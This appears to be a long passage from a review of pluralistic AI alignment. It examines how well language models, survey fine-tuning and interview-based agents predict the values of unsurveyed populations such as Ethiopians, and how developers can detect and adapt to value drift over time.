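The survey's two main dimensions, traditional against secular-rational values and survival against self-expression, leave out most of what divides people within a country. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) described respondents from twelve countries, including Ethiopia, in about 60 words each, giving their age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on both dimensions. Ziaei estimated that the best possible single guesses from these descriptions would have only 31 per cent of the standard deviation of people's real answers, which means the descriptions explain about 10 per cent of the variance (0.31 squared).

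Ethiopians may also care about something missing from the data altogether. Many Ethiopian Orthodox Christians avoid animal products on fasting days, so they may want recipes that fit the fast. Kang's theorem on user diversity implies that a system can't reliably learn to score recipes on this if no training user cares about it.

Demographic facts are weak predictors of an individual's values, and nationality is a better guide to a country's average than to any one citizen. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Within a country, five demographic facts together had a typical correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, explaining about 4 per cent of the variance. This fits the earlier finding that value profiles inferred from people's ratings usually predict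 their other ratings better than demographic details do.

The assumption that the relation carries over is the hardest to check. Suppose that in the 40 countries, 60 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of other people prefer secular advice, and that one adult in ten in the new country is a graduate. The prediction is then 33 per cent (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30). If the real rates there are 20 and 15 per cent, the true share is 15.5 per cent. Researchers can leave out a surveyed country, predict its values from the other countries and measure the error, but the result is a guide to the new country only if that country is no more unusual than the ones they tested.

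### Asking a model to answer for someone else

The method that takes the least effort is *persona prompting*, in which the developer describes a person or group to a language model and asks how they would answer. This draws on what the model learned about the group from its training text, which may include much that the comparisons lack.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four types of prompt. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. The first type used the country's language without naming the country. The second named the country as the user's home, the third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

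The researchers measured the distance between each model's answer and the distribution of real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the models' English answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the real distribution. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance; a negative number means the distance grew.

| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person from there |
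|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but the largest improvements removed only about a fifth of the distance. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer to each question and a single answer can't match a divided population. If 60 per cent choose yes and 40 per cent choose no, the best single answer is still 0.4 away.

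In Wang's experiment, two small open models simulated 685 respondents from each European country. When the description gave only age and gender, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding information about politics, education, work and income to the country's name slightly lowered the correlation. The models were therefore applying one assumption about the country to everyone in it.

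On 11 of the 42 questions, the models also ranked the countries in roughly reverse order. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. This happened mainly because the prompt gave the answer scale as bare numbers, and the models misread which end meant agreement. Describing the two ends in words largely solved the problem. Wang could find this error only because there were real answers to compare against, which a developer with no data from the population would not have.

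A simpler method did better than either model. Wang predicted each country's average from those of its regional neighbours, without using the country's own answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the better model, and the simpler method was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Any claim that a language model can predict the values of an unsurveyed population should therefore include this comparison. But the method needs surveyed neighbours that resemble the unsurveyed country, and these are easier to find in Europe than in many other regions.

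Larger commercial models may do better than the two that Wang tested. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared real and simulated averages on three survey measures across the 27 EU countries. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.73 for a Gemini model and 0.63 to 0.70 for a Claude model, but only 0.19 to 0.48 for a GPT model. A high correlation means only that the countries are in roughly the right order. On one measure, Claude ordered the countries fairly well, but its estimates were too low on average.

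### Training a model on surveys

Developers can also fine-tune a language model to predict survey results. The model reads a question and the name of a group, and gives a probability for each possible answer. Training then reduces this penalty, summed over the answers:

penalty = Σ (real share) × ln(real share / predicted share)

Suppose 70 per cent of a group say yes and 30 per cent say no. A model that predicts 50–50 gets a penalty of 0.08, while one that predicts 95–5 gets 0.32, even though the second has the majority right. The penalty therefore favours models that report disagreement over models that report only the most common answer.

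*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. The researchers trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with separate results for 22 groups of Americans, and tested them on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Error is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Fine-tuning reduced the error of Llama 3 70B from 0.160 with prompting alone to 0.096. Guessing all answers equally often would give 0.208. The best achievable error is about 0.033, which a fresh sample of real people would give, so fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between prompting and that limit.

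The training data contained no results by age group, but fine-tuning still reduced a smaller model's error on questions from other Pew surveys, from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those over 65. On average, the improvement for age groups was almost as large as for the groups in the training data.

However, this experiment withheld only group labels, so the training data still included people from the held-out groups. Older Americans had answered the training surveys and counted towards the results for Southerners or college graduates. The model learned a new way to divide a population it had already been trained on, which is much easier than predicting the values of a country where nobody was interviewed.

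In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) withheld whole countries from training. They trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on eight African countries, including Ethiopia, and on eleven countries with medium GDP. They repeated the tests with the country's name in the prompt replaced by that of a random other country. The table gives the scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match with the real distribution of answers.

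| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions from training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, questions from training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case, but 76 to 90 per cent of the gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Most of what the model learned was therefore how people everywhere tend to answer such questions, and only the other 10 to 24 per cent of the gain was specific to the country. Even that share may be an overestimate, because Wang found that naming the wrong country can be worse than naming none. Cao and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour method generally did worse than fine-tuning,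 so their models may have been stronger than Wang's untrained ones.

The drop on new questions matters more for alignment than the drop on new countries, because users ask an assistant about many things that no survey covers. The score fell to 0.78 when both the questions and the countries were new. Populations that no survey has reached may be harder to predict than these test countries. The models had probably read a lot about Ethiopia or Mexico before fine-tuning, perhaps including published survey results, but little text may exist about a small minority.

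### Flattened groups and caricatures

A model can predict a country's most common answer while missing the disagreement among its people. On questions used in training, Cao and colleagues' models picked the most common Ethiopian answer nearly 80 per cent of the time, one of their best results in Africa. Ziaei's later experiment measured how much the predictions varied from person to person.

Ziaei fine-tuned models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. All twelve countries were in the training data, so only the questions were new. The most accurate model predicted 57.9 per cent of answers correctly. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 per cent.

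The model's predictions varied only half as much as people's answers did. They kept 70 to 87 per cent of the real variation in the five Western countries, but only 16 per cent in Ethiopia and 11 per cent in Nigeria. One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while the real average in Kenya was 3.44. The prediction misdescribes what people think, and campaigners against domestic violence who relied on it would conclude that there were no attitudes to change. A developer would still be right to refuse to build an assistant that condones wife-beating in proportion to public opinion.

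A model that gives one best guess for each person will inevitably flatten some differences, because it can't reproduce those that the description doesn't explain. But Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya all fell below the 31 per cent that the descriptions would support on average. Much of the loss happened before the survey training. The original Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to continue text, showed no difference between Western and other countries. After the first stage of ordinary assistant training, its answers kept 81 per cent of the variation in Western countries and 43 per cent elsewhere. Using the original model would not solve the problem, because its answers varied more than people's and were slightly less accurate, which suggests that part of the variety was noise.

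Simulated groups can also be caricatures. As noted earlier, *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political views explain far more of the variation in attitudes among simulated Americans than among real ones. Flattening alone can produce such a result. Suppose group averages have a standard deviation of 1, and people within each group have a standard deviation of 3. Group membership then explains 10 per cent of the variance (1 / (1 + 9)). If a model shrinks both standard deviations to 0.5, membership explains 50 per cent, even though the group averages are now closer together.

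In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the simulations also made differences between groups two to four times their real size. A team using them to find the group that holds a view most strongly would have chosen the wrong one in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. But in Wang's experiment, the simulated country averages were only 22 to 28 per cent as spread out as the real ones, and Cao and colleagues also found predictions too similar across countries. A developer can't correct all the differences by shrinking or stretching them by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error varies with the model, group and question.

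### Predicting a population is easier than predicting a person

Defenders of simulation can reply that a developer often needs only the distribution of answers across a population. If 60 per cent of Ethiopians would choose a religious reply to a grieving user, a predicted 60–40 split is exactly right for the population, even though the best guess about each person is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in an average.

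*When Synthetic Users Fail* compared four models with a lookup table of the answers that people with the same demographic details usually give. For individual Americans, the best model only matched the table's accuracy of 58.9 per cent. In data from 63 countries, the best model was right 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for the table. When asked for percentages instead of a single answer, however, the models came close to the overall distribution of American answers, with a divergence of between 0.011 and 0.023, where 0 is a perfect match.

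The lookup table is a harsh standard for predictions about a population with no data, because it uses answers from the same country and no such answers exist for that population. But the good match is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers pooled people from all 63 countries in the international data. A model can match the pool while being wrong about every country in it.

The reply is therefore sound for a developer who wants to match a population's distribution, if someone has tested the predictions on similar populations. It doesn't help a developer who wants to personalise answers. If that developer sets new Ethiopian users' starting weights from a national average, the model will serve the 40 per cent in the example badly until they have made enough choices to correct the weights.

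A little data from a population can considerably improve the predicted distribution of its answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) sampled real respondents from ten countries and used some of their survey answers to write short descriptions of their values. Models then answered other questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. This generally gave smaller errors than naming the country or listing demographic details, and it helped most for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise predicted badly.

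The simulated answers still varied too little. Making a model's choices more random spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore changed the probability p of each answer, with value r, to

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

A larger T usually spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose β to restore the original average. They set T using other questions and found that the corrected distributions matched people's answers much better. Accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off. This approach can extend a short survey to questions it did not include, but it can't replace the survey, because the descriptions come from people in the country itself.

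### A new language does not bring new values

Another option is to apply a reward model trained in one language to answers in another. This can work if the underlying language model represents sentences with the same meaning similarly in both languages. A reward model trained on English comparisons might then score a clear explanation in Amharic higher than a muddled one.

But the scores still reflect the preferences of the people who judged the English answers. If they preferred secular replies to a grieving user, the reward model will score secular replies higher in Amharic too. It would then have transferred perfectly between languages but failed to predict what Ethiopians value. A benchmark of translated English comparisons can't detect this failure, because it keeps the original judges' choices.

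Wedgwood and colleagues found that language alone had little effect. Translating the question without naming a country made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Cao and colleagues repeated their training with the Chinese version of the survey, and the average score of Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.823 to 0.816. Their method therefore also works in Chinese, but it predicted the values of the same countries as before.

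The same pattern appears in open-ended writing. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that resembled people's and that human judges preferred. But the models' morals varied much less across languages and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. A fluent, well-liked answer in the local language is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects local values.

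Reward models struggle with different preferences even within one language. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives each of 1,097 English requests four answers in different styles, then rewords the request so that only one style fits. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a lawyer, while a casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked the fitting answer first 49 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice. The test covers style rather than values, and each reworded request contains a clue to the preferred style. An absent population's values are harder to infer because a request usually contains no such clue.

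To separate transfer across languages from transfer across countries, researchers could ask bilingual people to judge the same answers in both languages, which changes the language but not the person. They could then compare people from different countries who judge in the same language. A reward model that passes only the first test can apply the preferences it learned in another language, but it fails to predict the preferences of people from other countries.

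### From survey answers to preferences about AI

Most of these experiments predict answers to survey questions, but an alignment developer needs to know which AI replies people prefer. A person's survey answers may not show this. For example, a devout person may want a prayer in a condolence message but not in tax advice.

The evidence linking people's survey answers to their choices among AI replies is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that these choices varied widely along the World Values Survey's dimensions. In experiments by Oh and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, training on such choices brought models closer to survey data for some countries, but not for Brazil. None of these results shows how well a person's survey answers predict that person's choices. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their survey training would produce a better-aligned assistant.

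A direct test would give people in many countries both a values survey and a set of AI replies to compare. Researchers would use most of the countries to fit a model of how survey answers relate to choices between replies, then predict the choices in a country they had left out from its survey results alone. If this worked, developers could use existing surveys to predict the preferences of many populations that have never judged an AI model.

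Such a test should distinguish people's own values from their beliefs about their compatriots. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants answered 45 survey questions twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. A language model could easily learn the answers about most people from text about a country. Wang points out that a correct ranking of countries can't show whether it came from survey results or national stereotypes.

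### Agents that interview people first

An alternative is to ask people a few questions and let AI agents speak for them on others. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about a policy topic, then represents them in a written discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate AI model drafts a policy.

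In the main experiment, 746 Americans went through three procedures in random order. Each procedure ended with a policy that divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, the participant's own agent took the participant's place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

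Participants liked direct discussion best. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated it 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single model and direct discussion. On a questionnaire about procedural fairness, they closed 82 per cent of the gap, which was not significantly different from closing it completely.

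The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The published effect sizes imply that the agents closed 58 per cent of the gap on the direct comparison, but only 40 per cent on ratings given during the procedures. In the "direct discussion", participants talked to AI agents rather than to other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans. Satisfaction ratings don't measure accuracy, although participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions correctly.

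Anthis and colleagues ran another 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. They measured how closely the final budget matched the one wanted by the person the agent represented. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the match is 90 out of 100, because 10 per cent of the money is in the wrong place.

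People got a closer match if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Telling the agent to exaggerate those numbers also helped, but less than telling it to state them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Telling an agent to be more or less analytical made no significant difference.

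Two people with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because one wrote better instructions or used a better model. The organisers can fix the length of messages and give everyone the same model, but it is harder to stop people telling their agents to be stubborn. In the human experiment, 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Some also felt they had lost control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

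The method applies what a person says in a short interview to more decisions than they have time to consider. It doesn't predict the values of people who haven't been interviewed, so using it for a population with no data would still require finding and interviewing some of its members. The experiment covered only Americans from an online panel.

### When to ask instead

The people in Anthis and colleagues' experiment gave informed consent and could judge how well their agents had represented them. Members of a population absent from the data haven't agreed to have their values predicted and can't correct the prediction. Some may have good reasons to refuse, such as a persecuted religious minority that may not want a company to infer its members' beliefs, however accurately. Consent from a few members doesn't amount to consent from the whole group, but a developer who approaches them at least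 learns of the objection.

Researchers who build these methods mostly recommend them as preparation for surveying people. Suh and colleagues suggest using predictions to test a questionnaire or to decide which groups need a larger sample. Ziaei argues that simulated answers should never replace engagement with real communities, especially marginalised ones.

Asking people directly can also take only a small sample. The hardest case for a small sample is a population that splits evenly between the two ends of a scale from 0 to 1. Even then, the average answer of 100 people drawn at random would typically miss the true average by about 0.04, compared with 0.056 for Wang's neighbouring countries and 0.180 for the language model. Six people would still do better than the model, with a typical error of about 0.16. The difficulty is drawing people at random. An online panel may reach only city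 dwellers who speak English, which would skew the result.

Prediction is reasonable for setting a provisional default that users can easily change, such as how formal a reply should be. Developers should ask people directly when the answer would decide how a model handles religion, family or politics for a whole population. They can also treat disagreement between prediction methods as a warning. If an estimate based on neighbouring countries is that 30 per cent of people want religious advice and a language model predicts 70 per cent, at least one method is badly wrong, and developers can only find out which by asking members of the population.

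Asking people can also reveal questions the developer had not thought of. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) reports on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. In Singapore, a chatbot gives legal information to people in small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part. Professionals in poorer countries tended to use the models for more ambitious work than those in richer ones, sometimes in place of scarce lawyers and teachers. None of the AI companies Popken and Raman spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. A model trained on survey data could estimate how Singaporeans feel about courts in general, but the developer would have to know that people were relying on a chatbot to prepare their cases before asking the model how they feel about that.

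## Keeping up with values that change

A survey, however representative, describes people's values at the time they answered it. *Value drift* is a change over time in a population's distribution of values. A developer who keeps training on judgments from 2023 will miss any drift since then. Collecting new judgments helps only if the developer can interpret them, because people's answers can change even when their values have not.

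### Four reasons why answers change

In the hypothetical city from the first section, under-35s make up 30 per cent of adults. Of these, 70 per cent want blunt answers about parking, compared with 40 per cent of other adults, so overall support is 49 per cent. If a new university raises the under-35s' share to half, support rises to 55 per cent (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40) without anyone changing their mind.

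People can also apply the same values to a new situation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks them to. A system that learned only from this behaviour would wrongly infer that the employee cares less about honesty. New information can have a similar effect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of an answer only appear later. Someone may like a diet plan on first reading but rate it badly a month later because they have learned more about it, even though they still want the same things from it.

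Finally, some answers are unstable. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a person an 82 per cent chance of picking answer A, and the person judges the same pair twice, the two choices will differ about 30 per cent of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18), even if the scores don't change.

| What changed | How to find out | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| People's minds | Ask the same people the same questions later | Update their user weights |
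| Who belongs to the population | Compare people who stayed with those who joined or left | Reweight the sample to match the present population |
| The situation | Ask about old and new situations together | Keep the old judgments and collect more on the new situation |
| Nothing, but answers are unstable | Repeat a question within one session | Average several answers |

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams that tested ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Many found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". OpenAI concludes that a process for collecting opinions should be thorough enough to capture people's more fundamental values, yet sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes. But the report gives no figures for the daily shifts and does not separate their possible causes. Some of the shifts may have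 been chance, since two random samples of 100 people from an unchanged, evenly divided population will differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in six.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured instability directly by repeating questions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

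When people saw the same scenario repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Randomness alone could explain these rates, since a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores would produce them if the patients' scores differed by 1.4 to 2.75 points. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which randomness alone would not produce.

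Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices don't show which. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow a considered change of mind but not the effects of fatigue, and that telling them apart requires asking people for their reasons. The distinction affects many people, since the least stable group contained 153 of the 404 participants. Models of individuals in that group made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of those in the most stable group.

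Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors vote on AI models' answers, has a longer record. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Voters did not know which models they were judging and could declare both answers bad. The share of these verdicts averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

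Newcomers explain part of the rise, since people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who arrived in 2023. But returning voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. However, the data did not include the prompts themselves, so a subtler change in what people asked could still have contributed. The researchers identified voters by network address, which members of a household or office may share.

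During 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that had a winner. People had become harder to satisfy, but they still preferred the same answers. Preference comparisons would therefore have shown no drift, even though ratings of the same answers did.

### Giving old judgments less weight

The cheapest response to drift is to keep all the data but count recent comparisons more heavily. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a method they call non-stationary direct preference optimisation. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but let an answer's score change over time. They do not try to reconstruct the history of the scores. They fit only the current ones, and multiply the penalty on each comparison by

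weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present period, t is the period in which the person made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old data lose influence. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest period has a weight of 1, one made ten periods earlier has 0.60, and one made fifty periods earlier has 0.08.

If values have not changed, this wastes data. By the formula for effective sample size from the section on small groups, 100 equal batches of comparisons weighted in this way are worth only about 39 unweighted ones. The right γ therefore depends on how much people's preferences have moved, and Son and colleagues' theory recommends

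γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where d is the number of features that describe an answer and B is an upper limit on the total movement of the preference weights over all T periods. With 8 features, 100 periods and a limit of 2, γ is 0.95. If the weights may have moved four times as far, it falls to 0.90. The difficulty is that the developer must know B in advance.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using simulated drift. In one test, they gradually shifted the preferences in survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55 per cent for ordinary training. Giving the model the date of each comparison, instead of discounting, made little difference.

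In another test, the researchers switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. Discounting improved results by up to 20 percentage points when nearly all the preferences had recently reversed. When 70 per cent or fewer had reversed, it did no better than ordinary training. Few real changes in a population's values are likely to be larger than that. In a third test, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know.

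Discounting old judgments can also make a dataset more skewed. If a rural community gave judgments only in the first of 100 periods, a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per period would leave each one with less than 1 per cent of the weight of a new judgment. The developer would have to reweight the community's judgments to restore its share, or ask its members again.

Another drawback is that discounting by age treats all preferences as if they go out of date at the same rate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who starts to want longer answers but still likes a formal tone. Discounting everything would force a system to relearn the preference for formality, even though it had not changed.

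PEARL chooses one of several answers for a user and then learns from that user's rating. It keeps a table of how uncertain it is about each direction in which answers can differ. Ordinarily this uncertainty only shrinks as ratings arrive. PEARL raises it again when a prediction is surprisingly wrong, but mainly along the direction of the answer it misjudged:

new uncertainty table = old table + η × (prediction error)² × g gᵀ

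Here g is the list of numbers that represents that answer for that user, and η sets the size of the correction. An error counts as surprising if it exceeds the running average of errors for that user, in which the latest error has a weight of 70 per cent. Suppose the average is 0.10 and PEARL predicts a rating of 0.8 out of 1 for an answer that the user rates 0.3. The error of 0.5 triggers a correction, and the average rises to 0.38 (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.5). If the next error is 0.3, it does not trigger a correction because it is below the new average.

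On PRISM data with simulated changes in preferences, PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discounted all old data or discarded everything before a cut-off. It scored 4 points higher than a system that kept learning but always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. When preferences were stable, the two did about equally well. But PEARL made its correction after about 40 per cent of interactions, so it probably reacts to many ratings that are just erratic. An experiment with people who really changed their minds would show whether that matters.

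### Training again on new judgments

A developer can also collect new comparisons and train the model again. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes methods that do this while limiting how much the model forgets. One, CPPO, adjusts the weight of training examples to balance new improvements against preserving earlier behaviour. Another, LifeAlign, condenses recent preferences into a longer-term memory.

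The survey points out that old preferences differ from old facts. A model gets worse if it forgets the capital of France, but it improves if it drops a preference people no longer hold. If old and new judgments conflict, somebody has to decide which should count, and a method designed only to prevent forgetting will keep the old ones.

New judgments must also be comparable with old ones, and Chen and colleagues show that unchanged models can serve as a reference. When they subtracted the monthly change in judgments of other unchanged models, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This correction suits comparisons between models tested at different times, but it would be wrong for a developer who wants to know what people now expect, because it removes the rise in people's standards.

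*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to avoid retraining by including examples of the new preferences in a reward model's input. The paper finds that comparisons alone are not enough, so it adds the time each person took to choose, which carries information about how strong their preference is. Keswani and colleagues' results fit this idea, as participants who took longer gave somewhat less stable answers. But people may also be slow because an answer is long or because they were interrupted.

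### Forecasting where values are going

A model that keeps up perfectly with its users' values will still share their mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model may also entrench those mistakes, because many people now get information and advice from AI. They propose that alignment methods should learn from history how values change and anticipate the next change.

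To test this, they collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two sizes of Llama 3 on each of nine centuries. The 18 models stand in for people of those centuries, and a questionnaire measures the models' values on 19 dimensions. In one task, an algorithm receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them. In another, it gets a higher score for coming closer to the values of later centuries. A third task also simulates AI's influence on people's values.

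The simplest way to extend a trend is to assume that the last change will repeat itself:

next value = latest value + (latest value − previous value)

If support for a view rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the forecast is 60 per cent. The researchers applied this kind of calculation to preferences between pairs of answers, which required judgments on the same pairs from every century. They compared a simpler "first-order" version and a more elaborate "second-order" version with plain retraining on each century's preferences. The table shows scores for anticipating later values, where higher is better. Training started from either the previous century's model or the original one.

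| Method | RLHF, continued | RLHF, restarted | Direct preference optimisation, continued | Direct preference optimisation, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Second-order forecast | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Plain retraining, which makes no forecast, scored best. Forecasts helped only when the model was trained with RLHF and started afresh each century. The training method affected the scores more than the forecast did, and some of the low scores probably reflect training runs that damaged the model. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also acknowledge that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent, and that the texts, almost all in English, have little cultural diversity.

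The paper's own data show why extrapolating from a trend is risky. The religious content of the texts peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. Anyone who had extended the earlier rise would have aligned a model to values that later generations did not hold.

Even an accurate forecast would not show that the predicted values are right. Suppose support for punishing witches rises from 50 to 60 to 70 per cent over three generations, and a forecaster correctly predicts 80 per cent for the next. That prediction gives no reason to punish anyone. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it assumes no particular direction of moral change. Yet in two of their three tasks, they reward closeness to the values of later centuries and call this progress, which assumes that later values are generally better.

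Arguing that a change in values is an improvement requires looking at why it happened. If people adopted a new view after learning something true or hearing an argument they still accept on reflection, that counts in its favour. Klingefjord and colleagues at least address this directly in their moral graph, by asking participants to vote on whether a change of values made someone wiser. Forecasts have a more modest use in planning surveys, since a developer can ask more often about topics on which opinion seems to be changing quickly.

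### A jury that changes its members

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, asks readers to imagine that researchers had built AI in 1956, aligned it to the values of the time, and put it to use as widely as today's language models. People would now regard its values as repressive, and its continued use would hold back further change. Retraining everything whenever values move may cost too much, so Freedman proposes replacing only the cheapest part of the system:

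1. The developer trains a low-rank reward model on a large set of comparisons, then keeps its shared scoring functions fixed.
2. When someone asks a question, a language model writes several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one that the user sees.
3. After some time, new participants compare answers to a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits only their weights and makes their reward models available for future juries.

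Anyone with access to the system can therefore see how each juror ranked the answers, change the jury's membership, or count the same rankings by another rule.

Freedman's main voting rule is *instant runoff*, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to each juror's next choice. This is useful because language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors want a secular reply and split evenly between two similar ones, while 40 want the one religious reply. Under plurality voting, where the answer with the most first choices wins, the religious reply wins with 40 votes to 30 for each secular reply. Under instant runoff, one secular reply is removed and its votes pass to the other, which wins by 60 to 40.

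### Juries from three centuries

Nobody can collect judgments from the future, so Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Six scoring functions represent concerns from a questionnaire on moral attitudes: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman specified these dimensions and the three cohorts by hand instead of estimating them from data. Each cohort contains two camps. For example, 75 per cent of the 16th-century people are traditionalists, with average weights of 1.2 on purity and −1.0 on equality, while 70 per cent of the 21st-century people are progressives, with average weights of −0.6 on purity and 1.2 on equality.

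Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two separate instances of it rated each one on the six concerns. Each simulated person then made 20 comparisons, which Freedman used to estimate that person's weights. The test used 30 other answers to three questions about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

The estimated weights ranked pairs of these answers in the same order as the true weights 91 per cent of the time for the 16th century, 86 per cent for the 20th and 90 per cent for the 21st. So 20 comparisons can be enough when the six functions describe people's preferences completely and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulation guaranteed both conditions, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

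Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30 members for each test and recorded the most frequent winner under each of four voting rules: plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland. When all the jurors came from one century, the rules agreed in seven of nine cases. Both exceptions involved the 21st-century jury, and in both the winning answers differed but took the same side of the question. When a jury had ten members from each century, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

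| Question put to the mixed jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, because God set men over women | Extend the vote step by step to women who served in the war |
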